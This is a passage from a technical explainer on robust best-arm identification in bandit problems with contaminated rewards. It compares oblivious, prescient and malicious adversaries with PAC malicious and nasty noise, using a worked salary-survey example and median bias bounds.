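An oblivious adversary that deletes half of the distribution cannot prevent repeats, so about √M samples are enough. An adaptive adversary can find the repeats and delete them, which raises the requirement to about M. For M = 1,000,000, the requirement rises from roughly a thousand samples to a million. Because the number of samples needed can rise from n to about n², no general conversion can have an exponent below 2. The subsampling theorem achieves an exponent of 4. A prescient adversary could not carry out this attack, because it cannot choose which samples to delete.

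When the data can take infinitely many values, an adversary that sees the sample can even make a solvable task impossible. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a family of distributions in which most samples are uninformative, some come from a hidden finite set, and a rare marker identifies that set. Without corruption, the learner waits for the marker. An earlier theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues guarantees that the family remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds false points.

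If the adversary has seen the sample, it can add a false marker for a different set that also contains the observed points. The learner cannot tell which marker is genuine, and Lechner and colleagues proved that no sample size solves the problem. They describe the task as somewhat contrived. Their result does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem, because that theorem's bound grows with the logarithm of v and so gives no guarantee when v is infinite.

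## The malicious adversary, which chooses the samples to corrupt

The malicious adversary knows everything the prescient one knows, and it can also corrupt some true rewards more often than others. For the median, the ability to choose which rewards to corrupt matters far more than foresight, and it nearly doubles the unavoidable bias at low contamination rates.

### One condition fewer

Altschuler and colleagues define the malicious adversary in the same way as the prescient one, except that D and Y no longer have to be independent within a round. Y still follows F, and D still equals 1 with probability ε.

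The malicious adversary chooses a function π(y), the probability of corrupting a sample whose true reward is y. The average of π(y) over F must be ε. For the two weaker adversaries, π(y) equals ε at every y. At ε = 0.1, a malicious adversary could corrupt a fifth of the salaries above department A's median and none of those below it. It could instead corrupt every salary above 144 thousand, since exactly a tenth of A's staff earn more than that.

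### What one reply can look like

Huber's mixture requires D and Y to be independent, so it no longer describes the replies. It is replaced by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, also state it in terms of couplings, as the smallest possible probability that two random quantities differ when one follows the first distribution and the other follows the second.

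For a single reply, the malicious adversary can produce exactly those distributions that lie within total variation distance ε of F. It cannot go further, because X differs from Y only when D is 1, which happens with probability ε. To produce a given distribution H within that distance, it can proceed as follows (assuming that F and H have densities):

1. Where H has a lower density than F, corrupt true rewards with just enough probability to thin them out to H's level.
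2. Draw the planted values from the region where H has the higher density, in proportion to the excess.
3. If this uses up less than the full rate ε, mark further samples at random and plant their true values, which changes nothing.

At ε = 0.1, the malicious adversary can remove all of the top tenth of A's earners from the data. An oblivious adversary must remove the same fraction ε of the replies at every salary level, so nine tenths of those top earners remain.

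If the distance between H and F is at most ε, the share of replies below any given salary differs from the true share by at most ε. The observed median must then lie between the (½ − ε)-quantile and the (½ + ε)-quantile of F.

### Lemma 7 and the sorted list

Lemma 7 in the paper by Altschuler and colleagues extends this limit to a finite sample of n replies from one arm. Let

e = √(2·log(3/δ)/n).

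With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical median lies between the (½ − ε − e)- and (½ + ε + e)-quantiles of F. As in Lemma 6, the sample must be large enough to keep this range within the part of F where the assumptions apply.

The proof compares the replies with the sorted list of true salaries. Here it is for 1,000 replies from department B, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 5 percent:

1. Changing one entry moves the median by at most one place in the sorted list. If j replies are false, the empirical median is therefore at most j places above the middle of the true salaries.
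2. On average j is 100. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it exceeds 145 is at most 1.7 percent. If it doesn't, the empirical median is at most the 646th lowest true salary.
3. About 310 of the 1,000 true salaries should exceed 99 thousand. The 646th lowest can exceed 99 thousand only if at least 355 of them do, and the probability of that is again at most 1.7 percent.
4. The downward direction needs one more bound of this kind, on the true salaries below the middle. The three failure probabilities add up to 5 percent.

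The empirical median is thus very likely to lie between 61 and 99 thousand. The flags from the proof of Lemma 6 give tighter limits, even though D and Y are now dependent. The probability that a reply is false or its true salary is at least q cannot exceed ε plus the probability that the true salary is at least q, and the flags are still independent across rounds. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once in each direction then replaces e with √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), which lowers the upper limit from 99 to 94.3 thousand. The sorted-list proof, however, needs less independence, so it also covers a stronger adversary from another field, described below.

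### An attack on the lower half

Lemma 8 shows that the adversary can achieve the shift of ε in the quantiles. To raise the median, it leaves every true reward above the median unchanged and replaces each of the others, with probability 2ε, by the (½ + ε)-quantile of F. Half of all rewards are at or below the median, so the overall contamination rate is ½ × 2ε = ε, as the definition requires.

In department B, at ε = 0.1, this means replacing a fifth of the salaries up to 80 thousand with 90 thousand. Out of 1,000 true salaries, about 500 are 80 thousand or less, and the adversary changes 100 of these to 90 thousand, which doesn't look unusual. The remaining 400 and the 100 true salaries between 80 and 90 thousand make up the lower half of the data, so the median is 90 thousand, the 60th percentile of the true salaries.

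Chance can weaken the attack in a small sample. By Lemma 8, the median moves by at least ε − √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), measured in quantiles, with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 5 percent, the guaranteed shift is 6.1 thousand for 1,000 replies and 8.8 thousand for 10,000.

The attack uses no foresight. It always plants the same value, and whether it corrupts a reply depends only on that reply's true salary. The extra bias comes entirely from the dependence between D and Y.

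### Comparing the two biases

If F rises at the minimum rate assumed earlier, a shift of ε in the quantiles moves the median by at most

U = B·m₂·ε.

For the oblivious and prescient adversaries, the bias was B·m₂·ε/(2(1 − ε)). The malicious adversary's bias is larger by a factor of 2(1 − ε), which is 1.8 at ε = 0.1. This factor approaches 2 as ε approaches 0 and falls to 1 as ε approaches one half, where the median breaks down under either kind of corruption.

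The malicious adversary moves the median further because it chooses which salaries to replace. A false high reply raises the median only if it replaces a salary below the final median. When an oblivious adversary inserts 100 false high replies among 1,000, about 44 of them replace salaries that were already above the final median, and the other 56 raise the median by 5.6 percentiles. The malicious adversary replaces only salaries below the final median, so its 100 false replies raise the median by 10 percentiles.

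In both departments B·m₂ is 100 thousand, so at ε = 0.1 each median can move by 10 thousand instead of 5.6 thousand. With the same MAD, the shift would be 9.4 thousand if salaries were normally distributed and 8.1 thousand if they followed a Cauchy distribution.

The table gives the worst case for Pat with unlimited replies, in thousands. The last column repeats the effective gap under the weaker adversaries.

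| Contamination rate ε | Lowest observed median in A | Highest observed median in B | Effective gap, malicious | Effective gap, oblivious or prescient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 85 | 14 | 19 |
| 10% | 94 | 90 | 4 | 13 |
| 12% | 92 | 92 | 0 | 10 |
| 15% | 89 | 95 | −6 | 6 |
| 25% | 79 | 105 | −26 | −9 |

A smaller effective gap also means Pat has to send out more questionnaires, even when the corruption rate is low enough for Pat to find the right answer.

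### Identical replies at 12 percent

The malicious adversary can make the two departments indistinguishable at a corruption rate of only 12 percent, compared with 19.4 percent for the oblivious adversary. Both can make the whole distributions identical, not just the medians. In department A, 24 percent of the staff earn more than 130 thousand. The malicious adversary replaces half of these salaries with values spread evenly between 30 and 54 thousand. In department B, 24 percent earn less than 54 thousand, and it replaces half of these salaries with values spread evenly between 130 and 154 thousand. The replies from each department then follow an equal blend of the two true distributions.

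The same construction works for any two arms, including those whose rewards the median cannot rank. If the total variation distance between their true distributions is v, a malicious adversary can make their data identical once ε reaches v/2, and an oblivious one can do so once ε reaches v/(1 + v). For example, if 5 percent of visitors click one headline and 3 percent click another, the distance is 0.02. A malicious adversary then needs to falsify 1 percent of the click records to make the headlines look the same, and an oblivious one just under 2 percent.

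At 12 percent, any estimate of the true median based on the blended replies is the same for both departments, so it is wrong by at least 12 thousand for one of them. The observed median, 92 thousand, is wrong by exactly 12 thousand for each. So for uniform salaries, no other estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median, just as under oblivious corruption.

Pat stops being able to prove the answer well before the replies become identical. The share of replies below any salary differs from the true share by at most ε, so the true median must lie between the (½ − ε)- and (½ + ε)-quantiles of the replies. At ε = 0.1 these are the 40th and 60th percentiles, compared with the 45th and 55th when errors are independent of the true salaries.

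Suppose the adversary pushes A's median down and B's up as far as it can at that rate. Pat would then find a range of 84 to 104 thousand for A and 80 to 100 thousand for B. The observed medians, 94 and 90 thousand, are in the right order, but the ranges overlap from 84 to 100 thousand. The ranges separate under this attack only if the contamination rate is below 6 percent, compared with 10.7 percent under the worst oblivious attack.

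### Malicious noise and nasty noise

The word "malicious" has a different meaning in PAC learning, which studies how to learn a classification rule from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Valiant's malicious noise, as the term is used there, resembles the prescient bandit adversary rather than the malicious one. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), describe an adversary that knows the correct rule, the distribution of the examples and the internal state of the learning algorithm, but may act only at randomly chosen times.

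Blanc and colleagues also define "strong malicious noise", in which the adversary sees the whole sample and learns which examples it may change before it changes any. For one arm and a fixed number of samples, this adversary is the same as the prescient adversary.

Kearns and Li briefly mentioned a stronger adversary that arbitrarily modifies a fixed fraction of the sample, and gave bursts of transmission errors as an example. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, modelled an adversary that sees all the examples, chooses which ones to remove and replaces them with the same number of arbitrary examples. The only restriction is that the number of replaced examples follows the binomial distribution that independent coin tosses would produce.

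For one arm and a fixed number of samples, the models line up as follows:

| Model | What decides which samples are false | What the adversary knows when it plants a value |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious bandit adversary | Chance | No other samples |
| PAC malicious noise | Chance | The samples so far |
| Prescient bandit adversary, strong malicious noise | Chance | The whole sample |
| Malicious bandit adversary | Each sample's own true value, and chance | The whole sample |
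| Nasty noise | Anything in the whole sample | The whole sample |

Nasty noise is thus stronger than the malicious bandit adversary in two ways. A nasty adversary can decide whether to corrupt one reply based on all the other replies, which the bandit definition rules out by requiring the pairs (Y, D) to be independent. The number of false replies can also depend on the true data. For example, a nasty adversary could corrupt unusually many of department B's replies when the true salaries in the sample are high.

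*Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) states that nasty noise on a batch of one example reduces to PAC malicious noise. This is correct if the number of corrupted examples is drawn independently of the data. But Blanc and colleagues' definition lets the number depend on the data, as long as its overall distribution is binomial. Under that definition, nasty noise on a batch of one works like one round of the malicious bandit adversary, which sees the true reward before deciding whether to corrupt it.

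Lemma 7's proof also covers nasty noise, although Altschuler and colleagues state the lemma only for independent pairs. Step 1 holds for any list of numbers, step 2 needs only the number of false replies to be binomial, and steps 3 and 4 need only the true salaries to be independent. Adding up the failure probabilities does not require independence. With unlimited replies from one arm, a nasty adversary therefore cannot move the median further than a malicious one can. The tighter argument with flags does not work for nasty noise, because a nasty adversary can make the flags depend on one another.

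### When choosing the targets matters for classification

Blanc and colleagues asked whether nasty noise is harder than PAC malicious noise for polynomial-time classification algorithms to handle. The question matters little without the time limit, because an exhaustive search for the rule that fits the most examples keeps the error proportional to the contamination rate under both kinds of noise.

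Malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent only when the learner must cope with every possible distribution of examples. In that case, any class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with some increase in error.

The proof first compares malicious noise with an adversary that picks any distribution within total variation distance ε of the true one. The learner then receives independent samples from that distribution. This adversary can remove examples as well as add them, but removal only changes how often each kind of example occurs, and an algorithm that works for every distribution already tolerates that. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling theorem then extends the result to adversaries that see the sample before corrupting it.

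If the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues proved that for any factor r, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at a rate r times lower. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. This is a standard assumption in cryptography.

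The construction hides a secret key in the examples. Some examples each reveal one bit of an encoded version of the key, and the labels of the rest look random to anyone without the key. An adversary that can only add examples can contradict a bit by supplying the same example with the opposite label, but the learner can then detect which bit is unreliable. A nasty adversary also removes the original example, so it flips the bit without leaving a contradiction. Every string in the code has few ones, so the nasty adversary can turn them all into zeros, leaving an all-zero string that contains no information about the key.

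The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output doesn't change when someone adds a contradictory pair (one example with both possible labels). If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at some rate, some efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at any rate below half of that. An adversary that can only add examples needs two false ones to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the genuine example and one to insert the new one. Blanc and colleagues also proved, again assuming one-way functions exist, that the factor of two is unavoidable in general.

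The median has a similar property, which explains the factor of nearly two between the bandit biases. Adding one very low and one very high reply doesn't change the median. Turning 100 low replies out of 1,000 into high ones therefore has the same effect on the median as keeping all 1,000 and adding 200 high ones. In the second case 200 of 1,200 replies are false, so an oblivious adversary that corrupts 16.7 percent of replies moves the median as far as a malicious one that corrupts 10 percent.

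### The classical error floors

The unavoidable bias has counterparts in PAC theory. Kearns and Li proved that under malicious noise with contamination rate η, no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). They explained informally that 90 percent accuracy requires fewer than about 10 percent of the examples to be false. Bshouty and colleagues proved a lower bound of 2η under nasty noise. At a contamination rate of 10 percent, the two bounds are 11.1 and 20 percent.

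Each floor is twice the corresponding shift of the median. That shift is ε/(2(1 − ε)) for the prescient adversary and ε for the malicious one, so the malicious adversary's floor is 2(1 − ε) times the prescient adversary's.

The factor of two can be seen in an example where two candidate rules disagree about only one kind of email, which makes up a share t of all mail. Under malicious noise, the adversary presents this email with the wrong label whenever it can. The wrong label then has frequency η and the right one (1 − η)t. These are equal when t = η/(1 − η), and the learner then cannot tell which rule is correct. A nasty adversary can achieve the same effect at t = 2η by relabeling half of the emails of this kind. Under either kind of noise, a learner that must commit to one label is wrong about the entire share t in one of the two cases. An estimate of a median can avoid this by falling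 halfway between the two possible true values.

A classifier can also compromise by tossing a coin to label the disputed email. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised classifiers lower the minimum achievable error under malicious noise to η/(2(1 − η)), the same expression as the median's shift under the prescient adversary. In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieved this error only with samples larger than the set of all possible examples. With smaller samples, they reduced the error to six sevenths of the minimum for deterministic classifiers.

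Under nasty noise, the error floor for randomised rules is η, again equal to the median's shift, if the learner knows the distribution of the examples. Blanc showed that the floor is 3η/2, which is larger than the median's shift, if the learner must succeed for every distribution.

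## What may be correlated across arms, rounds and rewards

The definitions of the three adversaries rule out some dependences and allow others. In the table, Y is again the true reward, D is the corruption indicator and Z is the planted value.

| Dependence | Oblivious | Prescient | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different arms in the same round | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Between the pairs (Y, D) of one arm in different rounds | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
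| Between Y and D of one arm in the same round | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Between Z and the same arm's Y and D in the same round | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Between Z and the same arm's values in other rounds | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Between Z and other arms' values in other rounds | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Between the pairs (Y, D) of different arms in different rounds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

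Some entries read "not mentioned" because Altschuler and colleagues state their independence conditions separately for each arm. These omissions matter when a learner uses the rewards it observes from one arm to decide when to pull another.

### A fault that hits every arm at once

Suppose both departments answer Pat through the same online form, and on one day in ten the form saves nonsense. If each round is a day, a fault corrupts both departments' replies at once. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* models corruption this way. Its corruption indicator has no arm index, so one coin toss per round determines whether all arms' rewards are corrupted.

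Bozgan and Tekin instead give every arm and every kind of reward its own indicator. If Pat asked about salary and working hours, one answer could be false and the other genuine. They let the true rewards be correlated across arms and kinds of reward under all three adversaries.

Such correlations do not weaken the guarantees. Lemmas 6 and 7 bound the error for one arm using only that arm's data. A union bound then adds up the arms' failure probabilities, which does not require independence. If the estimate for each department fails with probability at most 2.5 percent, the chance that either fails is at most 5 percent.

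If the two failures always happened together, that chance would be only 2.5 percent. If they were independent, it would be 4.94 percent, so assuming independence would gain Pat almost nothing. The union bound also requires relatively few extra replies per department when there are many arms, because of the logarithm in Lemma 6. Going from two departments to 20 raises the number of replies per department by about 53 percent.

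Pat may be unable to notice the shared fault, because Pat asks only one department per round and chooses it before seeing anything from that round. If the adversary is oblivious and the rounds are independent, the replies Pat receives have the same joint distribution whether the departments share a coin or have one each.

Models with a corruption budget also let the adversary corrupt several arms' rewards in the same round. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) describes these models as counting only the largest change to any arm's reward in each round against the budget.

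### Corruption that comes in bursts

The pairs (Y, D) of one arm must be independent over rounds because the proofs use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent observations. Without this condition, the median could fail even if the contamination rate were exactly one in ten in every round.

In the extreme case, a single random draw decides whether all the replies are false. Each reply is still false with probability 0.1, as the model requires, but there is a 10 percent chance that every reply is false, however many Pat collects.

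Shorter bursts do damage too. Suppose Pat collects 1,000 replies from department B in ten batches of 100, and a fault turns all replies in a batch into 900 with probability 0.1, independently of the other batches. The average number of false replies is still 100. With independent corruption, Lemma 6's proof gave an upper limit of 90.3 thousand for the observed median, which the median reaches with probability at most 2.5 percent. The number of false batches changes the result as follows:

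| False batches | Probability | Typical observed median (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 80 |
| 1 | 39% | 85.6 |
| 2 | 19% | 92.5 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 101.4 or higher |

Overall, the median reaches 90.3 thousand in about 24 percent of such surveys.

The proof fails at the step that treats the flags as independent. A flag marks a reply that is false or whose true salary is high, and the corruption behind all 1,000 flags comes from only ten coin tosses. Lemma 7's proof does not work here either. It allows some dependence between replies, but it requires the number of false replies to be concentrated around its average, and here that number changes in steps of 100.

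If the bursts have a known maximum length, a larger survey restores the guarantee. Because the batches are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the share of flags in each batch, with the number of batches replacing the number of replies in the bound. For batches of 100, guaranteeing the same margin this way takes 100 times as many replies.

The timing of a burst also matters. If the first ten of 100 replies are false, false replies outnumber true ones until the twentieth reply, and an adaptive learner may abandon the best arm before then.

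Niss and Tewari simulated such an attack on bandit algorithms designed to keep regret low. Each run had five arms, 1,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 10. The adversary placed its false rewards at the beginning. Every algorithm they tested did poorly, including those built for contaminated rewards, although two recovered somewhat. They describe this kind of attack as an open problem for short runs.

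### When rewards decide the number of pulls

Even without corruption, the number of times a learner pulls an arm can depend on the arm's rewards. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that pulls an arm twice, pulls it a third time only if both rewards were 0, and then never pulls it again. If the arm ends up with three pulls, its first two rewards must have been 0. Given the number of pulls, the rewards are not independent draws from the arm's reward distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly.

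The effect on an estimate can be large. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, consider an experiment that stops when an arm first gives a reward of 1. If the arm gives 1 half of the time, the expected average of its observed rewards is 0.69 instead of 0.5.

The standard solution is to index rewards by pull count. Slivkins imagines a tape for each arm, with all its rewards written on it in advance, and the jth pull of the arm reveals the jth cell. For any fixed j, the first j cells are independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. A union bound over all arms and all values of j extends the guarantee to every prefix of every tape at once, including the prefix that the learner happens to see, regardless of why it stopped there.

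Shin and colleagues note that reading rewards from this prewritten table is statistically indistinguishable from drawing a fresh reward in each round. In their setting, the learner must choose arms using only past data and outside randomness, and each new reward must be independent of both. A prescient adversary can break this independence, because a planted value that the learner has already seen may depend on a future reward.

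### How a false reply can steer the next pull

Altschuler and colleagues formally define rewards as indexed by round, so a learner that pulls arm i in round t receives the sample for that arm and round. They do not discuss how this convention interacts with foresight, so the analysis below goes beyond their paper.

Correlation between arms across rounds can bias the observed median even when every reply is true. Suppose Pat asks department A in every odd round. If A's reply is below 104 thousand, Pat asks B in the next round, and otherwise asks A again. Suppose also that B's salary in each round equals A's salary in the previous round minus 24 thousand. Each department's salaries are independent over rounds and have the right distribution, so this meets the formal conditions. But Pat asks B only when B's salary is below 80 thousand, so the median of B's replies is 55 thousand, although the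 true median is 80 thousand.

One can exclude this by requiring the true rewards and corruption indicators in each round to be independent of those in all other rounds. Altschuler and colleagues mention dependence across arms only within a single round, so they may have intended this stronger condition. For an oblivious adversary, the condition is enough if it also covers the planted values. A prescient adversary can still make the rounds dependent through the values it plants.

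Suppose the rule for choosing departments is the same, rounds are independent, and ε = 0.1. A genuine reply from A sends Pat to B half the time, regardless of what B will answer. When A's reply is false, the prescient adversary looks at B's next reply. If that reply will be genuine and high, the adversary plants 5 in A, which sends Pat to B. If it will be low or false, the adversary plants 900, which keeps Pat at A.

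Call a reply from B high if it is false or if the true salary is at least 91.1 thousand. The probability of a high reply is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.389, or 0.45. On average, 1,000 pairs of rounds then go as follows:

1. A gives 900 genuine replies, and 450 of them send Pat to B. About 202.5 of the resulting replies from B are high.
2. A gives 100 false replies. The adversary sends Pat to B only in the 45 cases in which B's reply will be high.
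3. Pat receives 495 replies from B, and 247.5 of them are high. This is exactly half, so the median is 91.1 thousand.

Lemma 6 would limit B's median to 85.6 thousand with unlimited replies. Steering raises the bias from 5.6 to 11.1 thousand, which is more than the 10 thousand that a malicious adversary can cause in a sample of fixed size. The lemma is still correct, but it assumes that the pairs (Y, D) in the sample are independent draws from the right distribution, and here the adversary has influenced which pairs enter the sample.

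### Why indexing by pull count removes the problem

Now suppose Pat works through a randomly ordered list of B's staff. The adversary can still influence when Pat next contacts B, but not who is next on the list or that person's salary and corruption indicator. The adversary can therefore change only how far down the list Pat is at a given time. A bound over all prefixes of the list holds however far Pat has got, so with enough replies the adversary's bias is again at most 5.6 thousand.

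The proof by Altschuler and colleagues uses a bound of this kind. For an algorithm that drops weak arms along the way, they imagine that the learner continues to pull the dropped arms forever. Each arm then has an estimate after every possible number of pulls r, and they allow this estimate to fail with probability

6δ/(π²kr²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ over all k arms and all values of r.

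For one department and 1,000 replies, a number set in advance, Lemma 6 bounds the sampling error by 8.6 thousand at δ = 5 percent. If the bound has to hold for both departments after every possible number of replies, Pat needs about 6,000 replies from a department to get the same margin.

The right convention depends on the application. Indexing by pull count suits a list of respondents. On a news site, each round brings a new visitor who sees the headline the algorithm selects, so indexing by round is more natural. An adversary that knew how the next visitor would respond to each headline could then steer the algorithm as in the example.

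Some papers mix the conventions. Niss and Tewari draw a true reward for every arm in every round, but they number each arm's rewards by pull when they limit the false rewards.

### Whether the published algorithms have a gap

Altschuler and colleagues' simplest algorithm pulls every arm a preset number of times. Pat could write down the whole timetable before sending the first questionnaire, so no planted value can affect it. The lemmas apply under either convention.

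Their other algorithms work in sweeps. In each sweep they pull every remaining arm, then drop any arm whose estimate is too far below the best. With two arms, the schedule of pulls is fixed until one arm is dropped and the algorithm stops, so the adversary can influence only the stopping time, which the bound over prefixes covers.

With three or more arms, the published proof has a gap if every pull counts as a round. Once the learner drops department C, it reaches A and B in earlier rounds than it otherwise would, so an adversary that influences when C is dropped also influences which salaries Pat later sees from A and B. The proof assigns each arm one estimate after r pulls, but when every pull is a round, each possible schedule of pulls gives a different estimate.

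Counting a whole sweep as one round fixes the problem. Each sweep pulls every remaining arm a preset number of times, so an arm's next reward no longer depends on which other arms have dropped out.

The algorithm can instead keep counting single pulls and widen its margin. The basic version pulls each remaining arm once per sweep. After r sweeps, each of the other k − 1 arms has at most r possible histories, because it either dropped out after one of the earlier sweeps or is still in. Together, these histories form at most r^(k−1) timetables, and a union bound over them adds (k − 1)·log r to the logarithm in the sampling error. With three arms and 1,000 sweeps, the margin becomes about 31 percent wider.

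This second repair does not work for algorithms that choose an arm afresh before every pull. After t pulls, such an algorithm may have followed any of up to k^t timetables, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to t. The margin would therefore not shrink as data accumulate, so a guarantee of this kind for these algorithms needs either rewards indexed by pull count or a further restriction on what planted values may reveal.

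## Finding the best arm under the three adversaries

The number of pulls a learner needs depends on the effective gap, which is the true gap minus the biases of both arms. If the best arm has median m* and bias U*, and another arm has median m and bias U, the effective gap is (m* − U*) − (m + U). At ε = 0.1, Pat's effective gap is 12.9 thousand under an oblivious or prescient adversary and 4 thousand under a malicious one.

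### When the effective gap is not positive

Altschuler and colleagues state the general result that the example of the two departments illustrated. If the effective gap is zero or negative, the data may look the same whichever arm is better, so no algorithm can guarantee a success probability above one half, however many samples it collects.

A positive effective gap is an assumption about the true distributions that the data cannot always confirm. If the assumption fails, as it does for Pat under oblivious corruption at 25 percent, the algorithms below can still stop and return department B, because their stopping rules do not contain U.

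### Pulling every arm equally often

The simplest algorithm in the 2018 paper has three steps:

1. Choose a tolerance α and a failure probability δ.
2. Pull each of the k arms n times, with n large enough that each observed median is within U + α/2 of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ/k.
3. Return the arm with the highest observed median.

For the oblivious and prescient adversaries, Lemma 6 gives

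n = 8·(B·m₂/α)²·log(2k/δ),

where m₂ is now an upper bound on the MADs of all arms. For the malicious adversary, log(3k/δ) replaces log(2k/δ). In both cases n must also reach a minimum that does not depend on α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k estimates are accurate. The best arm's estimate is then at least m* − U* − α/2, and the chosen arm's estimate is at most m + U + α/2. Since the chosen arm has the higher estimate, its effective gap is at most α. The algorithm makes on the order of (k/α²)·log(k/δ) pulls in total.

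The chosen arm's true median can still be lower than the best arm's by α plus the biases of both arms, so the single U in the paper's definition of success has to cover both biases.

If Pat sets α just below 12.9 thousand, only department A meets the requirement. At δ = 5 percent, the formula gives about 2,110 replies per department.

### Dropping weak arms along the way

Uniform exploration has two drawbacks. Pat must choose α without knowing the effective gap, and the algorithm spends as many pulls on a hopeless arm as on a close rival. Altschuler and colleagues therefore adapt successive elimination, an algorithm that Even-Dar and colleagues designed for uncorrupted rewards. In sweep r, the basic version does the following:

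1. Pull every remaining arm once and recompute its median from all its samples.
2. Drop every arm whose median is more than 2α_r below the highest.
3. Stop if only one arm remains.

For medians, the margin is

α_r = B·m₂·√(2·log(π²kr²/(2δ))/r).

The term α_r shrinks as r grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in every sweep is within U + α_r of the true median. A weaker arm with effective gap Δ can then have an estimate at most 2α_r − Δ above the best arm's, so the best arm stays in. The weaker arm drops out at the latest when 4α_r falls below Δ. This takes on the order of (1/Δ²)·log(k/(δΔ)) pulls, and the total is the sum over all the weaker arms.

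The version for medians takes extra samples at the start, because Lemmas 6 and 7 do not cover very small samples. The number depends on the range over which the learner can trust the assumption that F rises at a minimum rate. Against the prescient adversary, about 54 initial replies per department are enough if Pat trusts the assumption at every salary, but about 5,350 are required if Pat trusts it only between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Against a malicious adversary at ε = 0.1, no sample size is enough with the narrower range, because the adversary can push the median to the edge of that range.

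The table gives replies per department at δ = 5 percent if Pat trusts the assumption everywhere. The figures for successive elimination are approximate stopping points under the worst corruption.

| | No corruption | Oblivious or prescient, ε = 0.1 | Malicious, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective gap (thousands) | 24 | 12.9 | 4 |
| Uniform exploration, α just below the gap | 610 | 2,110 | 23,900 |
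| Successive elimination | 3,100 | 11,800 | 146,000 |

Successive elimination needs more replies here because its decisions must be correct after every sweep, without the gap being known in advance. It needs fewer than uniform exploration when there are many weak arms. Suppose Pat also surveys 28 departments with the same spread and medians of 54 thousand. Against a prescient adversary, uniform exploration then needs about 102,000 replies in total, while successive elimination typically stops after about 66,000.

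### What the learner must know in advance

The algorithms need the constant B and upper bounds on ε and the MADs. Altschuler and colleagues concede that B and the bound on the MADs would be hard or even impossible to estimate in practice. They compare the need for these values to the usual assumption in mean-based bandit problems that the variance has a known bound. B depends only on the shape of the distributions, not their position or scale, so it is known if the shape is known.

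For rewards with known limits, they suggest using the width of the permitted range as the bound on the MADs. This is safe but requires many more samples. If Pat knows only that salaries lie between zero and a million, the bound is one million instead of 25,000, and the required number of replies rises 1,600-fold, to over three million per department.

The bound on ε is also hard to avoid. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) notes that one can compute the sample median without knowing ε, but that the usual confidence interval around it depends on ε. The paper constructs an interval for unknown ε, which it describes as a recognised open problem.

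### How good the chosen arm is

Pat might also want a guarantee about the salaries in the chosen department, for example that 80 percent of its staff earn at least a certain amount. Altschuler and colleagues derive such guarantees from the observed median and MAD, without additional samples. The MAD also has an unavoidable bias, which they bound by (1 + 2κ)U, where κ limits how tightly the distances from the median may cluster around the MAD.

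For uniform salaries κ is 2, so the bound at ε = 0.1 is 27.8 thousand, which is more than the MAD. In department A, 80 percent of staff actually earn at least 74 thousand. If the false replies happen to leave A's distribution unchanged, the theorem still guarantees only about 35 thousand, even with unlimited replies.

Estimating the relevant percentile directly works much better here. The true 20th percentile must be at least 72 thousand, the 18th percentile of the replies. Altschuler and colleagues prefer the MAD because it covers many percentages at once and needs assumptions about F only near its centre and the MAD.

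### Why faster elimination methods fail

Without corruption, some algorithms need fewer pulls than successive elimination. Median elimination, also by Even-Dar and colleagues, drops the lower half of the remaining arms after each phase. It is allowed to drop the best arm as long as some surviving arm is almost as good. If the permitted losses in mean reward over successive phases are α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on, they add up to at most α. Exponential-gap elimination, which Zohar Karnin and colleagues published in 2013, also relies on losses adding up in this way.

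Effective gaps are not additive. Suppose a department E has the same spread as A and B and a median of 92 thousand, halfway between theirs. Under oblivious corruption at ε = 0.1, the effective gap is 0.9 thousand between A and E, 0.9 thousand between E and B, and 12.9 thousand between A and B. The two small gaps sum to 1.8 thousand, which is 11.1 thousand less than the gap between A and B, because each of them subtracts the bias of E.

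An adversary can exploit this by changing which arm it favors from one phase to the next. In one phase it lowers A's rewards and raises E's, so that A may be eliminated. In the next it lowers E's rewards and raises B's. B may not have been eliminated yet, because median elimination tolerates some inaccurate estimates to save pulls. An oblivious adversary can do this too, since the distributions it draws corrupted rewards from may differ from round to round. Successive elimination is safe from this attack because it keeps the best arm until the end.

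### The lower bound

Altschuler and colleagues also prove that some problems require a number of pulls of order

Σ 1/max(Δ, α)² · log(1/δ),

where the sum runs over the weaker arms and Δ is each arm's effective gap. The theorem covers contamination rates below 1/15 and holds for all three adversaries.

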